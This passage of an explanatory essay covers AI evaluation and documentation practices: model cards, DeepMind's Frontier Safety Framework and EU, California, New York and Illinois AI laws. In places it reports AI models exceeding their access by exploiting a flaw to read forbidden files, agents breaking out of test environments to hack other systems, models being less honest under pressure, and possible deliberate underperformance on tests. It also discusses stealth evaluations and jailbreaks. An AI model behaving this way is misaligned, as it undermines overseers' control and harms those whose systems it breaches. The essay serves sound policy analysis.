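*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project despite the similar name. Reuel, Chim and colleagues doubt that developers will fill in yet another form, so their software gathers published test results from existing databases and lets readers trace a headline score to the test behind it. For instance, a database might list a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on a mathematics benchmark called MATH. The software shows that the score comes from MATH-500, a particular version of the benchmark, and how it was calculated.

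Applied to 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results, the software revealed how little of this evidence anyone can check:

- For 96.5% of the results, the source omitted at least one basic setting that another researcher would need to repeat the test.
- For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

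When the researchers compared reports on the same tests, they found that third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and developers had filled in none. Vladimirova and colleagues had shown how much such settings can matter for bias.

This design could include results by group, such as dialect or age band, because it allows a benchmark's score to be split into parts, like separate algebra and geometry scores on a mathematics test. But the software can only collect results that somebody has already measured and published.

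### Was the card emptied or adapted?

The companies could argue, with a good deal of evidence, that the model card had to change because the models did, though a critic could say they kept its name and discarded its purpose. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A smile detector has no such ability. It would be a mistake to leave this ability out of GPT-6 Astra's card to make room for error rates by age.

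The new documents also disclose the models' faults. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models, and that during outside testing it exploited a security flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. OpenAI admits that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. It also keeps a log of changes to the card, including corrections to some health scores and the removal of a chart. Arnold and colleagues had proposed a stricter version of this log for FactSheets. The best of these cards are much more candid and detailed than the two examples that Mitchell and colleagues wrote.

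Adaptation doesn't explain why the results by group disappeared. DeepMind's 2021 comparison of dialects used a model that was already general-purpose. OpenAI still had a section on fairness in 2025, and its models had not suddenly become more general by the following September. One innocent explanation is that newer models do so well on the old bias tests that the results are no longer informative. OpenAI has retired several security tests for that reason. But when its older tests of harmful requests became too easy, it built harder ones from real conversations, and it could have done the same for bias.

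Incentives probably explain more. Customers can read a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking as evidence of its capability, whereas reporting a higher error rate for one dialect only embarrasses the company. Companies also often don't know who their users are, and might have to collect sensitive data to find out.

That difficulty doesn't apply to test questions the company chooses itself. OpenAI already grades Astra's answers to a large set of health questions, and could report the scores separately for questions about women and about men.

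## DeepMind's thresholds for catastrophic risk

Jigsaw learned from its users that its toxicity classifier was biased, and then trained a better one. DeepMind's researchers worry about harms that would leave no time to train a better model. If a model helped someone release a pandemic pathogen, the disease would keep spreading even if the developer withdrew the model that same day. The researchers therefore want developers to find out what a model can do before releasing it, and to decide in advance which abilities would call for which safeguards.

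### The argument for putting catastrophic risk first

This concern dates from DeepMind's earliest years. Shane Legg, who founded the company in 2010 with Hassabis and Suleyman, called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, and put an engineered pathogen second. He said the chance of human-level AI leading to extinction might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. In May 2023, Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

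Much of the argument depends on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%, the increase amounts to an expected 100 deaths a year. There is still about a 98% chance that a decade will pass without an attack, so a developer who waited for evidence of harm would probably see none and conclude that the model was safe.

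The calculation depends on a probability that is hard to estimate, and Legg's own guess spanned a factor of ten. If the true increase in probability were a thousand times smaller, the same calculation would give one expected death every ten years, and the developer might do more good by spending the money on fixing a classifier that treats people unfairly today. DeepMind's researchers partly avoid the problem by testing what models can do, which is easier to measure, but somebody still has to judge how likely people are to use those abilities.

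A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) once others have stolen them or the company has published them. Some present harms are also permanent for the person affected, such as a child whom an agency wrongly takes from a family. A catastrophe differs from these harms mainly in that it could hit a great many people before anyone had learned from a smaller case.

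### From a research paper to a company rule

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed a testing programme to address this concern. The 21 authors came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and nonprofits. As a rough guide, they suggested counting a risk as extreme if it could cause tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order.

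They proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm, and an alignment evaluation tests whether it is inclined to. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, manipulation and help with acquiring weapons. As a rule of thumb, a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a user was malicious or that the model itself pursued harmful aims. The results would then help the developer decide whether to continue training or release the model, what to tell outsiders and how well to protect the weights.

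Shevlane and colleagues also warned against trusting the tests too much. Harm depends on the world around a model as well as on the model itself, and neither these tests nor a SMACTR audit can check for a danger that nobody has thought of.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind tried such tests on the first Gemini models in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The tests covered persuasion, cyberattack, and a model's ability to spread copies of itself and to reason about itself. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but some early warning signs. Two months later, DeepMind published the first version of the Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for testing models and responding to the results.

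| Version | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Adds deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims |
| 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation, and extends safety reviews to some large uses inside the company |
| 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Adds a lower class of thresholds, and recommends stronger protection of weights at three levels |

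The dates come from Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, who found that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September. The contents of the first two versions come from summaries in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, titled *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains the third version, which also addresses models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

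The first version of the framework aimed for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), calls for a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another only if they have meaningful new abilities that could undermine the original case for release. This lets Google avoid unnecessary tests, but an outsider could have checked a fixed schedule more easily than a judgment about which new abilities are meaningful.

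Other companies have written similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most such policies define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that eight, including Google DeepMind's, set conditions for halting development.

### The five critical capability levels

To set a critical capability level, Google works out the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and then defines the smallest set of abilities the model would need. The current framework has five such levels. For each, it recommends how well the whole industry should protect a model's weights, on a scale it adapts from RAND, a US research organisation.

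| Level | What a model at this level does | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to do the same | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, with the same result | 2+ |
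| AI research, acceleration | Has already made AI progress much faster than in the past | 3 |
| AI research, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Google added Level 2+ to the scale to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The framework allows somewhat weaker security for models that could aid cyberattacks than foreign states' interest in them might suggest, because defenders can also use AI and stricter security would slow innovation. Models that could automate AI research get the highest security level because anyone who stole one might soon build far more powerful models.

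A model reaches the acceleration level only after AI progress has sped up, which is odd for an early-warning system. Google therefore looks at its own rate of progress as well as at tests when assessing this level. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

Google's choice of domains also involves judgment. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google says it focused on the domains where its internal experts considered severe harm most likely. Discrimination is not among those domains. The framework leaves every risk below its thresholds to the company's AI Principles and other practices, so a model could pass every test in the framework and still fail much more often for one group of users than for another.

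### One domain, from threat model to release

The CBRN chapter of the Gemini 4 Argon report follows the framework's steps closely and shows how they fit together. It begins with a threat model, which describes who might attempt an attack, what currently stops them and where a model could help. The framework concentrates on people with few or moderate resources because they stand to gain the most from a model's help, much more than a government with its own weapons scientists.

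Google next assesses whether the model reaches the critical level, measuring any increase in risk against a world without generative AI. This baseline is sensible because if Google compared each model with the one before, many small increases could add up to a large one without any single model reaching the level.

Testers then need evidence of how much the model would help. The easiest evidence to collect comes from fixed sets of questions, which the Argon report covers under "static evaluations". *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines the biological tests of eight AI companies. It finds that companies commonly rely on publicly described question sets, and that models soon score too high for the sets to be informative. It also finds that what a high score implies about the danger is uncertain. Somebody who can answer exam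 questions about a laboratory technique may still be unable to carry it out.

A controlled trial would measure more directly how much a model helps. Suppose 100 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model and another 100 with only a search engine. If 30 succeed with the model and 20 without it, the model appears to add ten percentage points. But the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the model may have made no difference. Error rates for small groups of people are uncertain for the same reason. Larger trials with real laboratory work are slow and expensive.

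A poor test result is reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. Attackers may give a model extra software tools or more computing time, so under the framework testers should do the same. The Argon report has a section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, a concern that did not arise with the face classifiers Buolamwini and Gebru tested. Another section covers tests by independent outsiders.

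Google's early warning is an alert threshold set slightly below the critical level, to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must analyse how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for a weapons-related critical level, but not the level itself.

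If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level, however, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the company change the threshold after seeing the result. Anthropic was more cautious in a similar position. According to Epoch AI, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not clearly rule out the need for them.

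There are two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the weights, because anyone who stole them could remove any restrictions Google had trained into the model. Deployment measures apply to people who use the model through Google's services, and include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring use, checking who users are and closing accounts. The Argon report tests how much of the danger these measures cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. It includes these tests for cyberattacks and weapons but has no such section for manipulation.

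When a model has reached a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body that the framework calls "the appropriate governance function" reviews the safety case before any outside release. The scope of the release matters because a few hundred known users pose less risk than the general public. Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

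### Why Argon has separate tracked-level assessments

Version 3.1 introduced the tracked capability level (TCL), which marks an ability that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google has defined two, and the Argon report assesses each separately from the critical levels.

The CBRN tracked level concerns the same people as the critical level, but smaller attacks. A model might really help with a small attack but not with a large one, so a model shown to be below the critical level may still reach the tracked level. If a model reaches only the tracked level, Google still has to assess the remaining risk and review it before release. Google doesn't have to write a safety case, and the framework recommends no particular level of security.

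The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, while the two critical levels in its domain measure ability in AI research. A model could be well below both research levels and still be good at hiding what it does. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant facts about the setting the model runs in, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when Google can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

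In 2025, Phuong and colleagues published tests for this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, with five tasks for stealth and 11 for situational awareness. None of the leading models they tested showed a concerning level of either. They reason that a model that fails such tasks almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming against its developer. A model that succeeds may still have no tendency to scheme, but its developer needs other evidence that it is safe, such as how it behaves and how well people can monitor it.

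For a model at this level, Google must repeat its assessment periodically and include risky uses inside the company. Covering internal uses is important because a model that writes Google's own code could do damage before any customer has seen it. The weapons, cyberattack and manipulation levels have no such rule. They require deployment safeguards only before outside release, and only adequate security for an internal model.

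The framework has no tracked level for cyberattack or manipulation, so it is unclear how it would apply to a model that made small online frauds a little easier for thousands of people. This kind of harm might be the more common one.

### How firmly the thresholds bind Google

The framework gives its reviewers a stronger position than SMACTR gave auditors, since Google can't publicly release a model that has reached a threshold until the governance function accepts the risk. But that function is part of Google, and the framework, whose chapter on governance is one paragraph long, doesn't say who its members are.

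Like SMACTR, the framework does not quantify an acceptable level of risk. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

A more specific weakness is that Google may take other companies' models into account when it decides on release, even though it measures a model's abilities against a world without generative AI. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google's release adds little danger, and the framework allows Google to conclude that the remaining risk is low. Each such decision can be correct, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The framework also lets Google accept weaker security than it recommends if rivals protect similar models no better.

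In its defence, Google argues that its restraint would achieve little alone. If one company withholds a dangerous capability and five others sell it, the public is hardly safer. The framework states that some of its measures will work only if the whole industry adopts them, which is a reasonable argument for common rules rather than voluntary ones.

The people who assess the risks are also no better protected from reorganisation than the Ethical AI team was. *Google's AI leadership shake-up puts Gemini execution and research retention under pressure* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Hassabis was stepping back from day-to-day control of Google DeepMind in August 2026. Later that month, Google prepared to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent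 and less able to identify risks in new models, according to *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026). A team outside DeepMind might find it easier to object to a launch. But lobbyists also have an interest in what Google's risk assessments conclude, so the move doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

### DeepMind's work on present harms, and Google Brain's on accidents

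DeepMind also published one of the broadest surveys of the harms that concerned Gebru and Mitchell. In December 2021, nine months after the "stochastic parrots" paper appeared, Weidinger and colleagues described 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They sorted these into six areas:

1. discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
2. leaks of private or dangerous information
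3. misinformation
4. malicious uses
5. harms from the way people interact with chatbots, such as trusting them too much
6. harms to jobs, to people without access and to the environment

The first area includes worse performance for some languages and social groups, which disaggregated evaluation measures. The fourth includes help with cyberattacks and weapons, the main subject of DeepMind's later Frontier Safety Framework. DeepMind listed both kinds of risk at first, but wrote formal release thresholds only for the second.

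The survey's authors were also a mixed group, including Geoffrey Irving, who studied how people could supervise very capable AI, and Abeba Birhane, known for finding racist and misogynistic material in large datasets. Iason Gabriel and Will Hawkins co-wrote both the survey and the 2023 paper on extreme risks.

Some DeepMind research continued the work on toxicity almost directly. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) used Jigsaw's Perspective to measure and reduce toxic output. The scores improved, but the models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and in their dialects. An overall toxicity score would not have shown this decline, just as an overall accuracy score did not show the failures that *Gender Shades* found.

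Google Brain, which later housed the Ethical AI team, also produced an early and influential paper on the safety of more capable systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had six authors, three of them at Google Brain. It discusses accidents, using the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to be careful, or switch off its camera because its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess.

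Another of their five problems was distributional shift, which occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. After learning to clean an office, the robot might behave dangerously in a factory. A face classifier has much the same fault if it learned mostly from light-skinned people and fails on darker-skinned ones. Amodei and colleagues avoided talk of extinction and argued that researchers could study accidents in ordinary machine-learning systems. They mentioned fairness as a related problem that others were working on.

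The technical problems in AI ethics and catastrophic risk overlap more than the institutions working on them do. A good test for failures on inputs unlike the training data helps with both. But a company has to decide separately whether to run that test on dialects or on weapons, and which result can delay a launch.

### The distraction argument

Gebru thinks companies talk about extinction while neglecting people whom AI already harms. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied that the letter focused on imagined risks and ignored harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers. They wanted regulation to force companies to be open about their systems and document their training data.

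Gebru restated the criticism in October 2026. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her as saying Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market their AI systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable the systems are. She said the three lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

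These are three separate charges, and the evidence for them differs. The charge of self-regulation fits the Frontier Safety Framework well, although she didn't name anyone at Google. Google writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed. But the same is true of model cards and SMACTR, which her own team proposed. The charge is more an argument for outside checks on both kinds of work than a reason to prefer one.

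Marketing is also a plausible explanation for warnings about catastrophic risk, since they can serve as advertising, but it can't be the only one. Legg was worried in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell, and many academics without a product share his concern.

She accurately describes the systems as faulty, but this does less to refute the catastrophic risk than it may seem, because unreliable systems can harm ordinary users and still help attackers. A tool that works one time in ten is useless to a nurse, but a hacker who can try it 20 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

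Jan Brauner and Alan Chan gave the usual reply in *Time* in August 2023, arguing that both kinds of risk need work and that taking catastrophic risks seriously doesn't require neglecting present harms. Societies deal with heart disease and pandemics at once, and some measures, such as independent audits, would help with both kinds of AI risk. This argument is convincing for society as a whole but less so for a single safety team in the month before a launch, because an engineer testing a model for weapons risks can't test how it handles dialects at the same time.

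### Do warnings of extinction lower concern about present harms?

One part of the distraction argument is that talk of extinction diverts attention. If so, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias or misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), of the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried people were about different risks.

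The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, so they had evidently taken the headlines in. But the headlines did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. The samples were large, and participants were randomly assigned, so the headlines explain the change in concern, rather than prior differences between the groups. But reading a few headlines is far less exposure than years of news coverage. The researchers also measured concern, and people can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. Front-page space, legislative time and research budgets are fixed, so giving more to one issue can leave less for others.

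Erich Grunewald, a researcher who writes about AI policy, looked beyond surveys in late 2023, in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*. Grunewald examined policy decisions, internet searches, social media followings and fundraising, and found no sign that warnings of extinction had drawn attention away from present harms. The indicators are rough, and interest in all aspects of AI was growing that year, so present harms could have gained attention while getting a smaller share of it.

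Gebru's argument is probably strongest when applied to what happens inside companies, which neither study examined. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on bias was declining, and tests for catastrophic risk now fill far more of the longest safety documents. This could be because work on catastrophic risk displaced work on bias, or because the companies lost interest in bias for commercial reasons and would have dropped it anyway. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider would need to know how many people at Google worked on each subject every year, and who decided that.

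## What laws require from each approach

Companies decide how many people work on fairness or on catastrophic risk, but the law now requires some of this work. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires work resembling both approaches. New York City regulates bias in hiring software, and California, New York State and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk.

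### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act places its heaviest documentation duties on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, education, policing or the courts. Before selling such a system, the developer must write a technical file for regulators. Several entries in *Annex IV*, which lists the file's contents, resemble the Ethical AI team's papers. The developer must explain in "datasheets" where the training data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it. The file must also state the system's accuracy for the particular groups it is meant to serve, which requires a disaggregated evaluation. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, which model cards never required.

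The Act also regulates the data itself. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate measures against them, and ensure that the data is "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. A datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild only has to disclose that most of the people pictured are white, but a developer who wanted to train a high-risk system on the dataset would probably have to add pictures of people who aren't white.

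None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for uses such as hiring and policing now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers start on August 2, 2028. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late.

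Testing for bias by comparing groups can require data on people's ethnicity or health, which European privacy law restricts. The same amendment added Article 4a, which lets developers of any AI system process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, the article explicitly creates no duty to look for bias.

Developers will mostly assess their own systems. Brajovic and colleagues, who adapted the model card to the draft Act in 2023, expected this and thought outside assessment would be compulsory only in a few areas such as medical technology. An ordinary model card won't be enough for the file. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) concluded that existing templates didn't meet the Act's requirements over a system's whole life, and wrote new ones for data, models and applications. The high-risk category is fairly narrow,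 and Jigsaw's toxicity classifier would probably fall outside it.

### The documentation form for general-purpose models

Language models such as Gemini fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2, 2025. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, the developer must publish a summary of the training content, give information to companies that build products on the model, and keep technical documentation for the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

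For the first two duties, the EU's voluntary code of practice offers a Model Documentation Form. It covers the model's architecture, training methods, distribution and capabilities, according to Mondaq's *Another EU AI Act Milestone*. The form is the closest official counterpart to the model card, but the public doesn't see it. The AI Office must request it, and under the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), national authorities can obtain the information through the Office only when they strictly need it for their supervision. Most open-source models are exempt.

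The form includes a question about how the developer looked for bias in the training data, but none about error rates by group. The EU will therefore require results by group for a program that sorts job applications, but not for the general-purpose model it might be built on, so the company that builds the hiring program will have to run the tests.

### Google's summary of Gemini 3's training data

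Of the three documents, only the training summary is public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name and link to each large public dataset they used. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public datasets for its medium, such as text or video. Developers must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. The Commission wrote the template largely for copyright holders, but also to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is and guard against discrimination.

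Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven related models. It names no public datasets. In the template's space for listing them, Google wrote that its datasets came from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" and included many media types and languages. In the space for domain names, it gave nearly the same answer and linked to general information about its crawlers.

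The summary does disclose that Google trained the models partly on users' chats with its Gemini apps and on text generated by other Gemini 3 models. Park's *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that Google ticked the highest size range for every medium, including more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Park also fairly points out that some details, such as the proportions in which Google mixed its sources, are missing because the template doesn't require them. That doesn't explain the missing dataset names, since the Commission asked for more detail about public datasets than about private ones precisely because they are public.

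Google also published its summary late. Developers must publish the summary by the time a model goes on the EU market, which for Gemini 3 Pro was November 2025. The first version of Google's summary is dated July 2, 2026.

Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found in March that no major provider had published a summary, although many had released updated models. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026. That week the two researchers' group at Trinity College Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, counted 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The timing suggests that the prospect of fines had more effect than the duty itself. None of the developers had listed the websites they crawled.

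The AI Accountability Lab grades summaries with its own scoring system. Its *Gemma 4* (2026) gives a C to Google's summary for an openly available model. That summary differs only minimally from the one for Gemini 3, and its section on public data scored 7% for transparency and zero for usefulness. The lab's count of missing summaries is more debatable. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as having none, even though Google names that model in the Gemini 3 summary. The Commission allows one summary for several models if its content would be identical for each, and an outsider can't tell whether that is true here.

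### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted, because it requires employers to publish test results by group. Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and gender bias. They must also notify applicants.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, including combined groups such as Black women, and divides it by the highest share for any group. If a tool recommends 50 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women, the rates are 25% and 18%, and the women's impact ratio is 18/25, or 0.72. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign in American employment law. According to FairNow's *NYC Local Law 144*, the city's law doesn't explicitly forbid employers to use a tool with a lower ratio, although discrimination in hiring is already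 illegal. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

The impact ratio compares selection rates, not error rates, so it is a looser version of demographic parity and has the same weakness. To find out whether a tool is less accurate for women than for men, employers would need to know which applicants were suitable, but they seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

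*Null Compliance* (2024) measured how many employers were following the law. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or less than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The true rate of compliance could be higher, because the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their software is covered, and those without covered software don't have to post anything. That discretion is a serious flaw, since an employer who expects a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits.

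The city hasn't made up for this with enforcement. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the responsible department found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible violations. The state comptroller's office called enforcement "ineffective" in its audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

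### The laws on catastrophic risk

The EU places further duties on the developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice are the most capable ones. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes a definition of systemic risk that includes harm to "fundamental rights", so discrimination on a large enough scale could count. But the four risks that signatories of the code of practice must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are close to the domains of Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

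California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic danger, but an employee with complaints about discrimination like Gebru's or Mitchell's would have to rely on other laws.

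New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is broadly similar, but from 2028 it will also require large developers to have a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits.

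| Law | What the public sees | What officials receive | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Not the technical file | Technical file | None for most uses |
| EU, general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Model documentation, on request | None required |
| EU, systemic risk | Summary of training content | Risk assessments and serious incidents | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
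| New York City | Audit results | Nothing routine | Yearly audit |
| California | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Critical incidents within 15 days | None required |
| New York State | Safety framework | Critical incidents within 72 hours | No yearly audit |
| Illinois | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Yearly audit from 2028 |

SB 53 is also an example of the two approaches now sharing a method. Developers releasing a new frontier model must publish a report on matters such as its intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law expressly lets them do this in a system card or model card. Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards to show which groups of people a model performs poorly for. Developers can now use them to meet a legal duty to report on risks such as whether a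 model might help someone build a weapon, but SB 53 doesn't require any results by group.

As with model cards, nobody independent has to check these documents, except in Illinois. SB 53 partly compensates by making the documents binding. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Releasing a new frontier model weeks before its card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably be illegal in California today. But a developer can still write a framework that is easy to comply with. So the Illinois audits will add much more if auditors can question a company's thresholds, not just confirm that the company kept to them.

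### Penalties and enforcement

The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the duties on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €300 billion, the limit would be €9 billion. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act up to $1 million for a first one, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company it covers. New York City fines employers $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, which a large employer could easily regard as cheaper than an audit.

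The fairness laws are therefore either weakly enforced or not yet in force, while regulators have started to act on the safety of advanced models. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office will tolerate empty training summaries, but it is easier to prove that a summary names no datasets than to prove most violations.

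### Evidence of influence on the drafters

The best evidence that the documentation papers influenced legislators is the AI Act's vocabulary. Recital 89 encourages developers of open-source AI components to follow "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets". A recital explains a law and creates no duty, but the phrase "model cards" has no plausible origin other than those papers. The training summary template also calls for a link to the model card if there is one. The word "datasheets" in Annex IV is slightly weaker evidence because engineers used it long before Gebru and colleagues did, though the details about provenance, labelling and cleaning closely match their questions.

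The Foundation Model Transparency Index is another link between documentation research and the law. Wan and colleagues state that the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models incorporated the Index's 2023 edition, whose indicators drew on research including the datasheet and the data statement. This is the researchers' own account of their influence, but it is more credible because Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the Index, was a vice-chair for the code's transparency chapter.

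The remaining requirements only resemble these approaches. The Act's requirement for accuracy by group could have come from Mitchell and colleagues, but also from Europe's long-standing discrimination law. Local Law 144 has an older source, the four-fifths rule, which American regulators adopted for hiring tests in 1978. No law in the table prescribes SMACTR, and the two that require yearly audits require independent auditors, whereas SMACTR relies on employees.

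DeepMind's influence is just as hard to isolate. The state laws require the kind of framework that it had already published voluntarily, but OpenAI and Anthropic had done the same, and researchers from all three companies co-wrote the 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks. The EU's code may also have influenced Google, which added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code listed it as a risk that signatories must assess.

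## Changes in products and release decisions

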